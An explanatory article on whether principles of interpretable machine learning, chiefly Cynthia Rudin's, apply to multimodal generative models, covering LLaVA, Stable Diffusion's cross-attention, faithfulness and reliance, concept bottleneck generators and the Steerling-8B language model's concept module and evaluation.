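# Explaining multimodal generative models, and whether the principles of interpretable machine learning apply to them

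## What multimodal generative models do, and what an adequate explanation was taken to be

A multimodal generative model is a machine-learning system that handles more than one kind of data, usually text and images, and whose output is new material: a sentence, a report, a picture. Most research on explaining such systems concerns two types. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, usually under the guidance of a written prompt. (Some diffusion models write text in a similar way, by filling in masked words.)

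People use multimodal generative models to draft reports on medical scans, answer questions about photographs and illustrate text, and they often want to know why a model produced a particular output. Methods for explaining outputs are older than these models. Researchers developed most of them for predictive models, which take an input and return one label or number, such as the probability that a released prisoner will be arrested again. That work also produced a set of standards for good explanations, but it is far from obvious that they apply to a model that writes three paragraphs about an X-ray.

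### From an image to a sentence

LLaVA is among the simplest vision-language models to describe. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it by joining two existing networks: CLIP, an image encoder that its developers had trained to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna, a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Vicuna cannot use these directly, because its input has to consist of the kind of vector that stands for a token (a word or a piece of a word). So LLaVA multiplies each image vector by a matrix $W$, whose entries it learns in training:

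$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the patch vectors and $H_v$ the resulting "visual tokens", each as long as a word vector. From there on the language model processes the picture as if it were a stretch of text. The visual tokens enter the same sequence as the question, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $X_a$ with $L$ tokens is therefore a product:

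$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token $x_i$, given the image, the instructions and everything in the answer so far.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the successor model, LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and raises the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. At that size the encoder yields a 24-by-24 grid, or 576 visual tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). A ten-word question thus arrives alongside 576 vectors that correspond to no word. Training does not force a visual token to stand for something a person could name. The encoder also mixes information between patches before the language model receives anything, so the vector in the top-left position may carry information about the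 whole scene. A heat map over the 576 positions therefore may not show which parts of the picture the information came from, though it is easy to read it that way.

LLaVA's training also bears on explanation, because the model learned to produce step-by-step reasoning about images from text generated without access to them. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those examples from captions and object coordinates, and about 77,000 of them contained step-by-step reasoning about an image.

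*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes the three-part design of encoder, projector and language model as typical. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), keeps all three parts but also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Anyone tracing the image's influence in that model therefore has several entry points to check.

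### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is the usual example of a text-to-image diffusion model, and its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A separate network, an autoencoder, first learns to compress images into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and to restore images from it. The diffusion model then removes noise from the latent rather than from pixels.

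To train it, one takes the latent of a real image, adds noise $\epsilon$, and has a network predict that noise from the spoiled latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and an encoding $\tau_\theta(y)$ of the caption $y$. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly predicting the noise and removing some of it. The paper's sample pictures from text prompts took 200 steps. The second half of the autoencoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

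The prompt gets in through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder turns the tokens of the prompt into vectors (Stable Diffusion typically uses CLIP's text encoder, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains), and layers inside the denoising network then compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ holds a "query" vector for each location on the image grid, while $K$ and $V$ hold a "key" and a "value" vector for each prompt token. The network scores every location's query against every token's key, divides the scores by the square root of the vector length $d$, and uses the softmax function to turn each location's scores into weights that add up to one. Each location then receives the sum of the value vectors, multiplied by those weights. Suppose the prompt is "a horse beside a red barn" and the weight on "barn" at some location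 is 0.7. The layer then adds mostly the value vector for "barn" at that location, which pushes the next noise prediction there towards something barn-like.

This happens on grids from 64 by 64 locations down to 8 by 8, and again at every denoising step. The weights for one word, laid out over the grid, form a map of where the network drew on that word. These maps are a by-product that makes diffusion models tempting to explain. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the mechanism as allowing each location to attend to the relevant parts of the prompt. "Relevant" is too strong, because a weight records how much of a word's vector reached a location but not what the denoising network, with its roughly 860 million parameters, then did with it.

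### Five principles from predictive models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the habit of explaining black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the case against it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, then set out five principles:

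1. An interpretable model obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand.
2. Interpretability permits a decision about whether to trust a model. It does not create trust, and it may well lead to distrust.
3. Nobody should assume that interpretability requires a sacrifice of accuracy.
4. People should expect to revise both the measure of performance and the measure of interpretability as they work with the model.
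5. For high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models where possible, in preference to black boxes with explanations attached.

The scheme rests on a distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. Designers constrain an interpretable model during design or training so that people can follow its reasoning. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, make the same distinction using the terms "interpretability" and "explainability", though many authors use the two words interchangeably.

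Rudin and colleagues turn the first principle into a training objective, which in short notation reads:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left[\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i) + C \cdot P(f) \,\right] \quad \text{where } f \text{ must obey } R$$

Training searches a family $\mathcal{F}$ of possible models for the best one, $f$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $f$ does on the training example $z_i$, and is averaged over all $n$ examples. The interpretability penalty $P$ grows as the model gets harder to follow, and the number $C$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss. For a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, the penalty can be the number of endpoints, or leaves. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions and $C$ is 0.01, an extra leaf improves the combined score only if it cuts the error by more than one percentage point. The interpretability constraint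 $R$ is a rule the model must satisfy even if breaking it would improve accuracy, for example that the predicted risk must never fall as a patient's blood pressure rises.

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a low penalty does not guarantee a model that people can use. The penalty also has to suit the domain. A risk score that a doctor must memorise needs to be short, but using only a few pixels would not make a photograph classifier easier to understand. As their fourth principle, they therefore recommend building many interpretable models and letting domain experts choose between them, because the experts' reasons show what "interpretable" should have meant.

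The claim about accuracy is the boldest of the five. Rudin's favourite case is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs, and by her account it predicts no better than three rules about age and past crimes. In her own work on New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Simple models with readable results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved performance far more. Rudin and colleagues also show two decision trees for a standard test problem, one with 16 leaves that classifies 69.4% of unseen cases correctly and one with 9 leaves that classifies 73.2% correctly. The smaller tree was grown by a better method, so the comparison shows only that a model can become smaller and more accurate at once. For images, they cite interpretable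 neural networks that match black boxes on hard benchmarks, but this evidence, like the rest, comes from prediction tasks.

Rudin's argument for the fifth principle begins with the point that an explanation matching a black box on every input would equal the original model, making the black box unnecessary. A simpler approximation must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and if it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, the user does not know which explanations belong to the other 10%. Even when the outputs agree, the approximation may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the outputs of a model that does not use it.

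The argument rules out a replacement for the model that is both simple and perfect, but it does not rule out narrower statements. A statement such as "covering this corner of the image changes the answer" can be entirely true of a model that nobody understands.

The criticism applies most strongly to saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that contributed to an output. They are a form of attribution, which scores how much each part of the input, or each training example, contributed. Rudin and colleagues describe three estate agents pricing a house. The black-box agent gives only a price. The saliency agent adds that the price came from the roof and the back garden. The interpretable agent shows the client comparable properties, compares their roofs and gardens with this house's, and works through the calculation. The saliency agent's client learns which features the agent looked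 at, but not how the agent got from them to a price.

A figure in Rudin's earlier paper illustrates the same point. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks nearly identical to the map of evidence for "transverse flute". A map that supports both labels cannot explain why the classifier would choose either one, although Rudin grants that it can show which parts of the image the classifier ignored.

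### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and reliance

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for the real reasoning behind a prediction about a defendant.

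In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, accept more of the correct answers and do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Therefore, neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their performance with it can establish that it is faithful.

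Jacovi and Goldberg's argument also counts against Rudin's position. They write that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. Researchers once regarded attention weights as inherently interpretable, until experiments cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, and they prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method could count as faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. This seems more workable than Rudin's all-or-nothing standard, which almost any short account of a large model would fail.

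A second pair of terms, trust and reliance, concerns the people who receive the explanation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. People can trust automation, or rely on it, too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

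Trust (an attitude) and reliance (a behaviour) usually go together, but not always. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add the case of a person who has to rely on a system they do not much trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI systems without changing their trust.

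Appropriate reliance means following a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone who always follows a very accurate system will get good results but is not relying on it appropriately, because they never distinguish good advice from bad. With this definition, researchers can test the principle that interpretability permits a decision about trust. A good explanation should improve people's choices case by case, and a rise in reported trust is not evidence of that improvement.

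### What changes when the output is generated

The most obvious change is the size of the output, which Schneider (2024) measures in bits in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*. A yes-or-no classifier produces one bit, and a classifier that chooses among a million classes produces about twenty. Generated text and images run to thousands or millions of bits; an uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels is about 6.3 million. Someone might ask about any decision in the result, such as why a report sounds gloomy or why a barn has two doors. No explanation can cover all of these decisions, so someone must first choose which to ask about.

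This open-endedness casts doubt on the principle of domain-specific constraints. A general-purpose vision-language model has no single domain to take its constraints from, because the same network describes X-rays for one user and receipts for another. On paper, the training objective carries over easily. Rudin and colleagues note that its loss can be replaced with the loss for a different learning problem, and a diffusion model's noise-prediction error would fit. The interpretability penalty is harder to carry over, because nobody yet knows what interpretability means for large language models, as Rudin said in the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026).

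Generative models also differ from rule lists in their use of chance. A rule list gives the same answer about the same defendant every time. A diffusion model starts from fresh noise, and a language model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Researchers can make the output repeatable by fixing the random numbers, but a truthful answer to "why is the horse on the left?" may then have to mention the starting noise, which has no meaning people can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common test of faithfulness that assumes a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. Sampling complicates this test because even identical prompts can give different results.

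The principle about trust is the one weakened here. Someone who understands a three-rule model knows what it will do with the next case. Even if they understand why a generative model produced one picture, they know much less about the next picture, which is the one they have to decide whether to trust.

Attribution methods for classifiers explain a number, such as the score for "malignant", but a written report has no such number. The product formula for LLaVA gives a probability for each token and for the whole answer, which researchers can use, but these are probabilities of exact wordings. "There is no fracture" and "No fracture is visible" may receive quite different probabilities, though a doctor would act on them in the same way.

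Without an agreed score, it is hard to test the claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy. Schneider observes that counting right and wrong answers gives a very limited picture of a generative model. Appropriate reliance is also harder to define, because if nine sentences of a report are right and the tenth is wrong, neither accepting nor rejecting the report is appropriate. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports the same difficulty for people who seek health information from language models. The principle of refining the measures with use applies better, since the measures still need a lot of refinement. Its method transfers less well, because domain experts can compare several small decision trees and say which one makes sense to them, but they cannot do this with the 235 billion parameters of the largest Qwen3-VL.

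Multimodal models also combine several inputs. If a model is given a photograph of a kitchen and asked "Is the mug red?", the answer depends on both the photograph and the question. An effect that arises only when two kinds of input come together is a cross-modal interaction. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps assume the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which is plainly false for the mug. Combined inputs are another difficulty for the principle of domain-specific constraints, because the familiar constraints no longer fit. Rudin and colleagues recommend generalised additive models, which add up separate contributions from each variable, for data in which variables interact at most in pairs. The words of a question and the patches of an image can interact in far more complicated ways.

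The remaining difference is an advantage, because people can often check a generated result immediately, by looking at the picture or comparing the report with the scan. To check a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend within two years, they would have to wait. This casts doubt on Rudin and colleagues' preference for interpretable models in high-stakes work, because they themselves waive the need for interpretability where people can verify or modify the output afterwards. They also preferred interpretable models only "if possible". Schneider notes that outsiders cannot see the internals or training data of the most widely used commercial systems, so most users cannot get an interpretable model of comparable ability.

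Researchers have responded to this in five ways. Some hold that designers should build generative models to be interpretable, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one attempt that uses constraints during training. Others think attribution still works, provided it measures how inputs combine and can trace a result back to prompt words or training examples. A third group wants an explanation to describe the model's internal computation, down to the components that together carry out a behaviour. A fourth relies on models' own explanations in words, such as a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. A fifth holds that people should check the output and its sources. This view draws on *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which found that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together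 than either does alone.

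## The view that generative models should be built to be interpretable

Developers normally train the most capable model they can and then look for ways to explain it. Rudin and others who think models should be built to be interpretable would first decide what an explanation has to contain, then train a model that can supply it. Few people have tried this with generative models, and most of the argument relies on two attempts by overlapping teams: a set of image generators from 2024 and Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in 2026.

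### Why noisy data favour simple models

Someone who fits a good model to a dataset could usually have found many others that are just as accurate but work quite differently. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is close to the lowest achievable:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} L(f') + \varepsilon \,\}$$

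Here $L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$, $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models under consideration, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of extra loss that counts as negligible.

Rudin told AIhub that a large Rashomon set is useful because it gives people a choice. If thousands of models predict equally well, some are probably simple, and some probably meet other demands, such as fairness. Rudin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a large set is more likely to include interpretable models.

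Noise helps to make the set large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reoffending depends so much on chance that no model could predict it correctly more than 70% of the time. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error of a model's score is then about 1.4 percentage points. A rule list that scores 69% and a neural network that scores 70% differ by less than that, so the data give no good reason to prefer the network. Rudin told AIhub that she and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

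*Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's statement for the US Senate, describes an interpretable score called 2HELPS2B that her lab developed with neurologists. A critically ill patient gets points for features of a brain recording, and a small table converts the total into a risk of seizure. Rudin says the score is as accurate as any black box that could be built from the same data. She also describes a 2018 competition on loan defaults whose organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, because they did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible. Newer algorithms have produced models for that dataset that fit on an index card and match the accuracy of deep learning.

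The Rashomon effect, in which training could produce many different models with similar accuracy, is also an argument against post-hoc explanation, because even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of those models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' paper on Steerling-8B, cites work in which explanations of models with nearly identical accuracy contradicted each other. The same feature could count for the answer in one model and against it in another.

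### Whether the argument reaches generative models

Rudin's original argument mostly does not apply to generative models, as she acknowledges. Her Senate statement distinguishes tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of ages and past convictions, from raw data, such as pixels or text. She says that very complex models do help with raw data, for example in computer vision, speech recognition and language generation. She also proposes that regulators ban black boxes from decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model for the task.

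Text is noisy, since dozens of words could reasonably follow "The patient was", but this doesn't make simple models competitive with complex ones. Noise hides the difference between them only when there isn't enough data to reveal it. Steerling-8B was trained on more than a trillion tokens, and at that scale even a tiny advantage per token is clear. In Guide Labs' experiments, the best model size grew steadily as the team used more computing power, and the loss kept falling. There must be an enormous number of equally good language models, but nothing suggests that any of them is small enough for a person to read.

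Rudin told AIhub that nobody yet knows what interpretability means for large language models, but she also called it an important direction for future work. One group in her lab is working on interpretable AI-generated music that composers could work with directly. A field that narrow may have conventions that researchers could turn into constraints.

A weaker version of the Rashomon argument still holds. If many models perform equally well, developers can choose one that meets a constraint, even if none of them is simple. Rudin's example for images is ProtoPNet, a neural network that classifies birds. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of typical birds of each species, scores each comparison, and adds up the scores. A person can't follow how the network computes each comparison, but can see which comparisons led to the label "clay-colored sparrow". Researchers have since tried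 to give generative models a similar stage that people can interpret.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. In the original design, a network first turns the input $x$ into concept values $c$, and a second function, often a weighted sum, turns those into the answer $y$:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; c \;\rightarrow\; y$$

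Birds are again the standard example. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a dataset of more than 10,000 photographs of 200 species, with 109 features of appearance such as beak shape. The network is trained to name the right species and to switch on each unit in a layer near the output exactly when a human annotator marked the corresponding feature. If the model then gets a species wrong, a user can look for the feature it misread, correct it, and see whether the answer changes.

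This design can't generate pictures without some changes, because no list of 109 features determines every pixel of a photograph. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, therefore put the bottleneck in the middle of a generator and gave it a second channel, $u$, for everything that the named concepts leave out:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; (c, u) \;\rightarrow\; y$$

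The second channel creates an obvious loophole. The generator could put a copy of "has a beard" into $u$ and ignore the named version, so that the display of concepts would have nothing to do with the picture. Two extra training losses are meant to prevent this. A concept loss penalises concept values that disagree with the labels. An orthogonality loss keeps the two channels apart, and *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), which applies the same method to protein sequences, explains that it minimises the cosine similarity between the two channels' vectors:

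$$\cos(c, u) = \frac{c \cdot u}{\lVert c \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A low value rules out a direct copy, but the generator could still store the same information by rotating the "beard" vector 90 degrees, which would give a cosine of zero.

The results suggest that the generators still use the named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* reports adding the layer to three families of image generator: generative adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and diffusion models. Ismail and colleagues then steered the generators by changing a concept's value before generating an image. On several datasets, this worked better than every method they compared it with, and in some cases ten times better. Changing the concepts would have had no effect if the generators didn't use them. However, the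 method needs someone to label the training pictures, and it explains only what the labels cover. For example, the concepts "beard" and "smile" can't explain why the background is green.

### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, uses a much larger bottleneck. Each block starts fully masked, and the model fills in one position at a time, beginning with the one it is most confident about. Ismail and Adebayo, who worked on the image generators, are on the team.

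*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines five conditions that make a model inherently interpretable. The first three concern causes. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output; the explanation must predict what happens when someone intervenes on them; and the intervention must be of a kind that the model met in training. To satisfy the prediction condition, the change in a token's score that the explanation predicts, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$, must be within a tolerance $\xi$ of the change that actually occurs:

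$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

The other two conditions concern meaning. The human description of each variable must be accurate, and the variables together must account for a large enough share of the output, with the unexplained part reported. Guide Labs says that a model can meet all five conditions even if some of its neurons are not understandable.

The company first needed a list of concepts but found no existing list that was large enough. Its pipeline, Atlas, split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a language model from Mistral to tag each one. This produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded roughly 17,000 incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts were left. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion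 passages of the training text.

Inside Steerling-8B, 32 layers of ordinary network turn the text so far into a vector $h$ for each position. The concept module splits $h$ into three parts before the model chooses a word:

$$\bar{h} = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Each named concept $i$ has a learned direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The 101,196 unnamed concepts have directions $U_j$ and activations $u_j$ of the same kind, but no labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left of $h$. The last layer scores each candidate token $y$ by multiplying $\bar{h}$ by a vector $W_y$, and since multiplication distributes over addition, the score is an exact sum:

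$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i \,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j \,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here is a small invented example. Suppose the model has written "The X-ray shows a" and gives the word "fracture" a score of 6.0.

| Part of the score | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: "bone injuries" | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Named: "medical imaging" | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
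| Named: "reassuring tone" | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| All unnamed concepts | | | +3.0 |
| Remainder | | | +0.6 |
| Total | | | 6.0 |

If someone sets "bone injuries" to zero at this last step, the score of "fracture" falls by exactly 1.8, to 4.2. If "mass" scored 5.0 with no contribution from "bone injuries", it becomes the model's first choice. Guide Labs contrasts this exact sum with post-hoc methods, which it describes as approximations.

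The three parts always add up exactly to $h$ because Guide Labs defines the remainder as $h$ minus the other two. The internal vector of any language model could be split this way, using any directions, and the sum would be just as exact. How informative the split is depends on how small the remainder is and whether "bone injuries" really stands for bone injuries, both of which depend on training and have to be measured.

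Training pushes on both with several extra losses. The concept loss has to cope with labels that say a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. It therefore combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at each masked token $t$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, the result is 0.64. Another loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, which shrinks the remainder. A third penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. It would detect the rotated copy that a cosine penalty misses, but it still can't detect nonlinear relationships.

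### Three kinds of attribution, and steering

Besides attributing an output to concepts through the sum above, Steerling-8B scores how much each prompt token contributed by comparing it with a mask token. The software moves in steps from the mask token to the real one and adds up how strongly the output score responds at each step. An ordinary language model has no good stand-in for a missing word, so deleting one may produce strange behaviour that is poor evidence of the word's role. Steerling-8B was trained throughout to predict text with some of the words masked, so a prompt with a masked word resembles its training data.

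Attribution to training data is less exact. The software converts a passage of output into a vector and looks up the most similar passages in an index of the training text. Guide Labs states that this measures similarity, not influence, so a retrieved passage may have had no effect on the output. The index also comes from a different model, so a small translation network has to map Steerling's vectors into it.

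Steering adds a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors as it generates text. To suppress a concept, the software also subtracts the concept's contribution from the word scores. At first, this raised the scores of some unrelated words. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing", for example, promoted "problem" and "breakpoints", because their vectors pointed away from that concept. The team now subtracts only from words whose scores the concept raises.

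The bottleneck made control possible, but the model had to be trained to respond to it. After the main training run, about a third of concepts never switched on at any steering strength the researchers tried. They tested 72 random concepts and had the Mistral model score the resulting texts from 0 to 2, once for how clearly the concept came through and once for quality. Steering had a combined score of 1.020, against 1.156 for naming and describing the concept in the prompt. A second stage of training, which included steering, raised the steering score to 1.148, about level with the earlier prompting score, which was measured on the less trained model.

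### What interpretability costs

To find out whether the concept module makes a model less capable, Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models: ordinary word-by-word models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. The team trained several model sizes at each computing budget and plotted how the lowest loss fell as the budget grew. For the interpretability measures, it fitted curves to all the results, not just the best model at each budget.

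The company says the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of computing power. The budgets it lists for the small models run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used far more, at $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that the module raises a model's loss by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. By its fitted curves, ten times the computing power lowers the loss of an ordinary model by about 13% without the module and 15% with it, and the loss of the diffusion model by about 11% and 15%. The paper warns against concluding that interpretable models improve faster, because the concept library is the same size in every model and holds back the smallest ones most. It makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The curves are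 good evidence that the increase in loss doesn't grow sharply over the range tested, but they don't predict its size well. The predicted loss for Steerling-8B was 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

A smaller experiment shows more clearly how interpretability affects performance. The team trained models of about a billion parameters with and without the remainder $\varepsilon$. Without it, everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. The loss was worse throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The team kept the remainder. A model can therefore be made interpretable in this way with little harm to its performance, but partly because it may bypass the concepts.

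Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0%), LLaDA 8B (61.8%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Guide Labs puts it within roughly 10% of its peers on average, and notes that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was larger after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% over six benchmarks and the five comparison models averaged about 45%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the concept module, because the other models also differ in their data and the length of their training. The results show that an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind can work, but not how much performance a model at the 2026 frontier would lose if it were built this way.

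This result supports Rudin's warning against assuming that interpretability reduces accuracy, since many people would have expected a much worse result. The experiments provide no evidence for her stronger claim that interpretability often improves accuracy by helping people find errors in the data.

### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

Guide Labs tracked four measures of interpretability, and all four improved as the small models used more computing power. The measures' values for Steerling-8B itself need some care to interpret.

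| Measure | After main training | After second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the score from concepts (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and its top words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

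A concept loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. In Guide Labs' tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability, regardless of the text, would also score about 0.002.

The most important row, the share of the score that comes from concepts, is easy to misread because it counts unnamed concepts along with named ones. In the invented X-ray example, the share would be $(2.4 + 3.0)/6.0 = 0.90$, close to the real figure of 0.893, although the named concepts supplied only 40% of the score. The share therefore doesn't show how much of Steerling's output has a human-readable explanation. The overlap between named and unnamed parts also rose sharply in the released instruction-following version, so the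 unnamed concepts may partly duplicate the named ones.

Names raise a different problem, concept leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name doesn't cover. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The variable's contribution to the score would be arithmetically correct, but its label would be misleading. This danger showed up in training. For part of the run, the team fed the model the true labels in place of its own concept predictions. When they stopped doing this early in test models, language ability was unaffected, but the score for how well concepts matched their top words stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7.

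Guide Labs also had people evaluate the library. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators saw the lists for 100 concepts, without the names, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They rated 55% of cases as recognisable, 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the lists without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from neighbouring concepts averaged at most 2.72.

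So the names describe the word lists well, at least where the lists make sense. But the lists came from the labelled training text, not from the activity of Steerling-8B, so the study supports the library more than it supports the trained model. The evidence for the model is in the last row of the table, where a language model did the rating.

That rater was the same Mistral model that had written the original tags and named the clusters. It also judged whether the labels fitted the passages and whether steering worked. If it misinterprets a concept such as "ranked-choice voting", its tags could contain errors that its later ratings fail to catch. Human ratings of tags and concepts were about 0.4 points higher than the model's, which is reassuring, but they covered only 50 passages at each stage. On passages it had not trained on, the labelling model's labels averaged 2.94 out of 5 (3 means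 that the concept is moderately present), and Steerling-8B learned its concepts from labels of about that quality.

Guide Labs designed the model, chose the measures and ran the tests, so it would be good for others to test it too. They can do so because the company has released both the base and the instruction-following versions.

### How much one readable layer can explain

Even an accurate set of concept activations explains only the last step. In the X-ray example, it shows that "bone injuries" had an activation of 0.9 and what followed, but not how the 32 layers below produced the 0.9. To find that out, a user would need methods for examining a finished model's internals, such as sparse autoencoders, as with any other language model.

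Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, agrees that interpretability belongs in the architecture but objects that a single bottleneck shows only one point in a computation with many steps, so it can't locate the step that went wrong. Yang proposes several readable checkpoints where a person or program could stop the computation before it reaches the output. A customer-service system, for example, could have a checkpoint for the refund amount. Yang admits that existing systems of this kind are mostly small and limited to one type of task.

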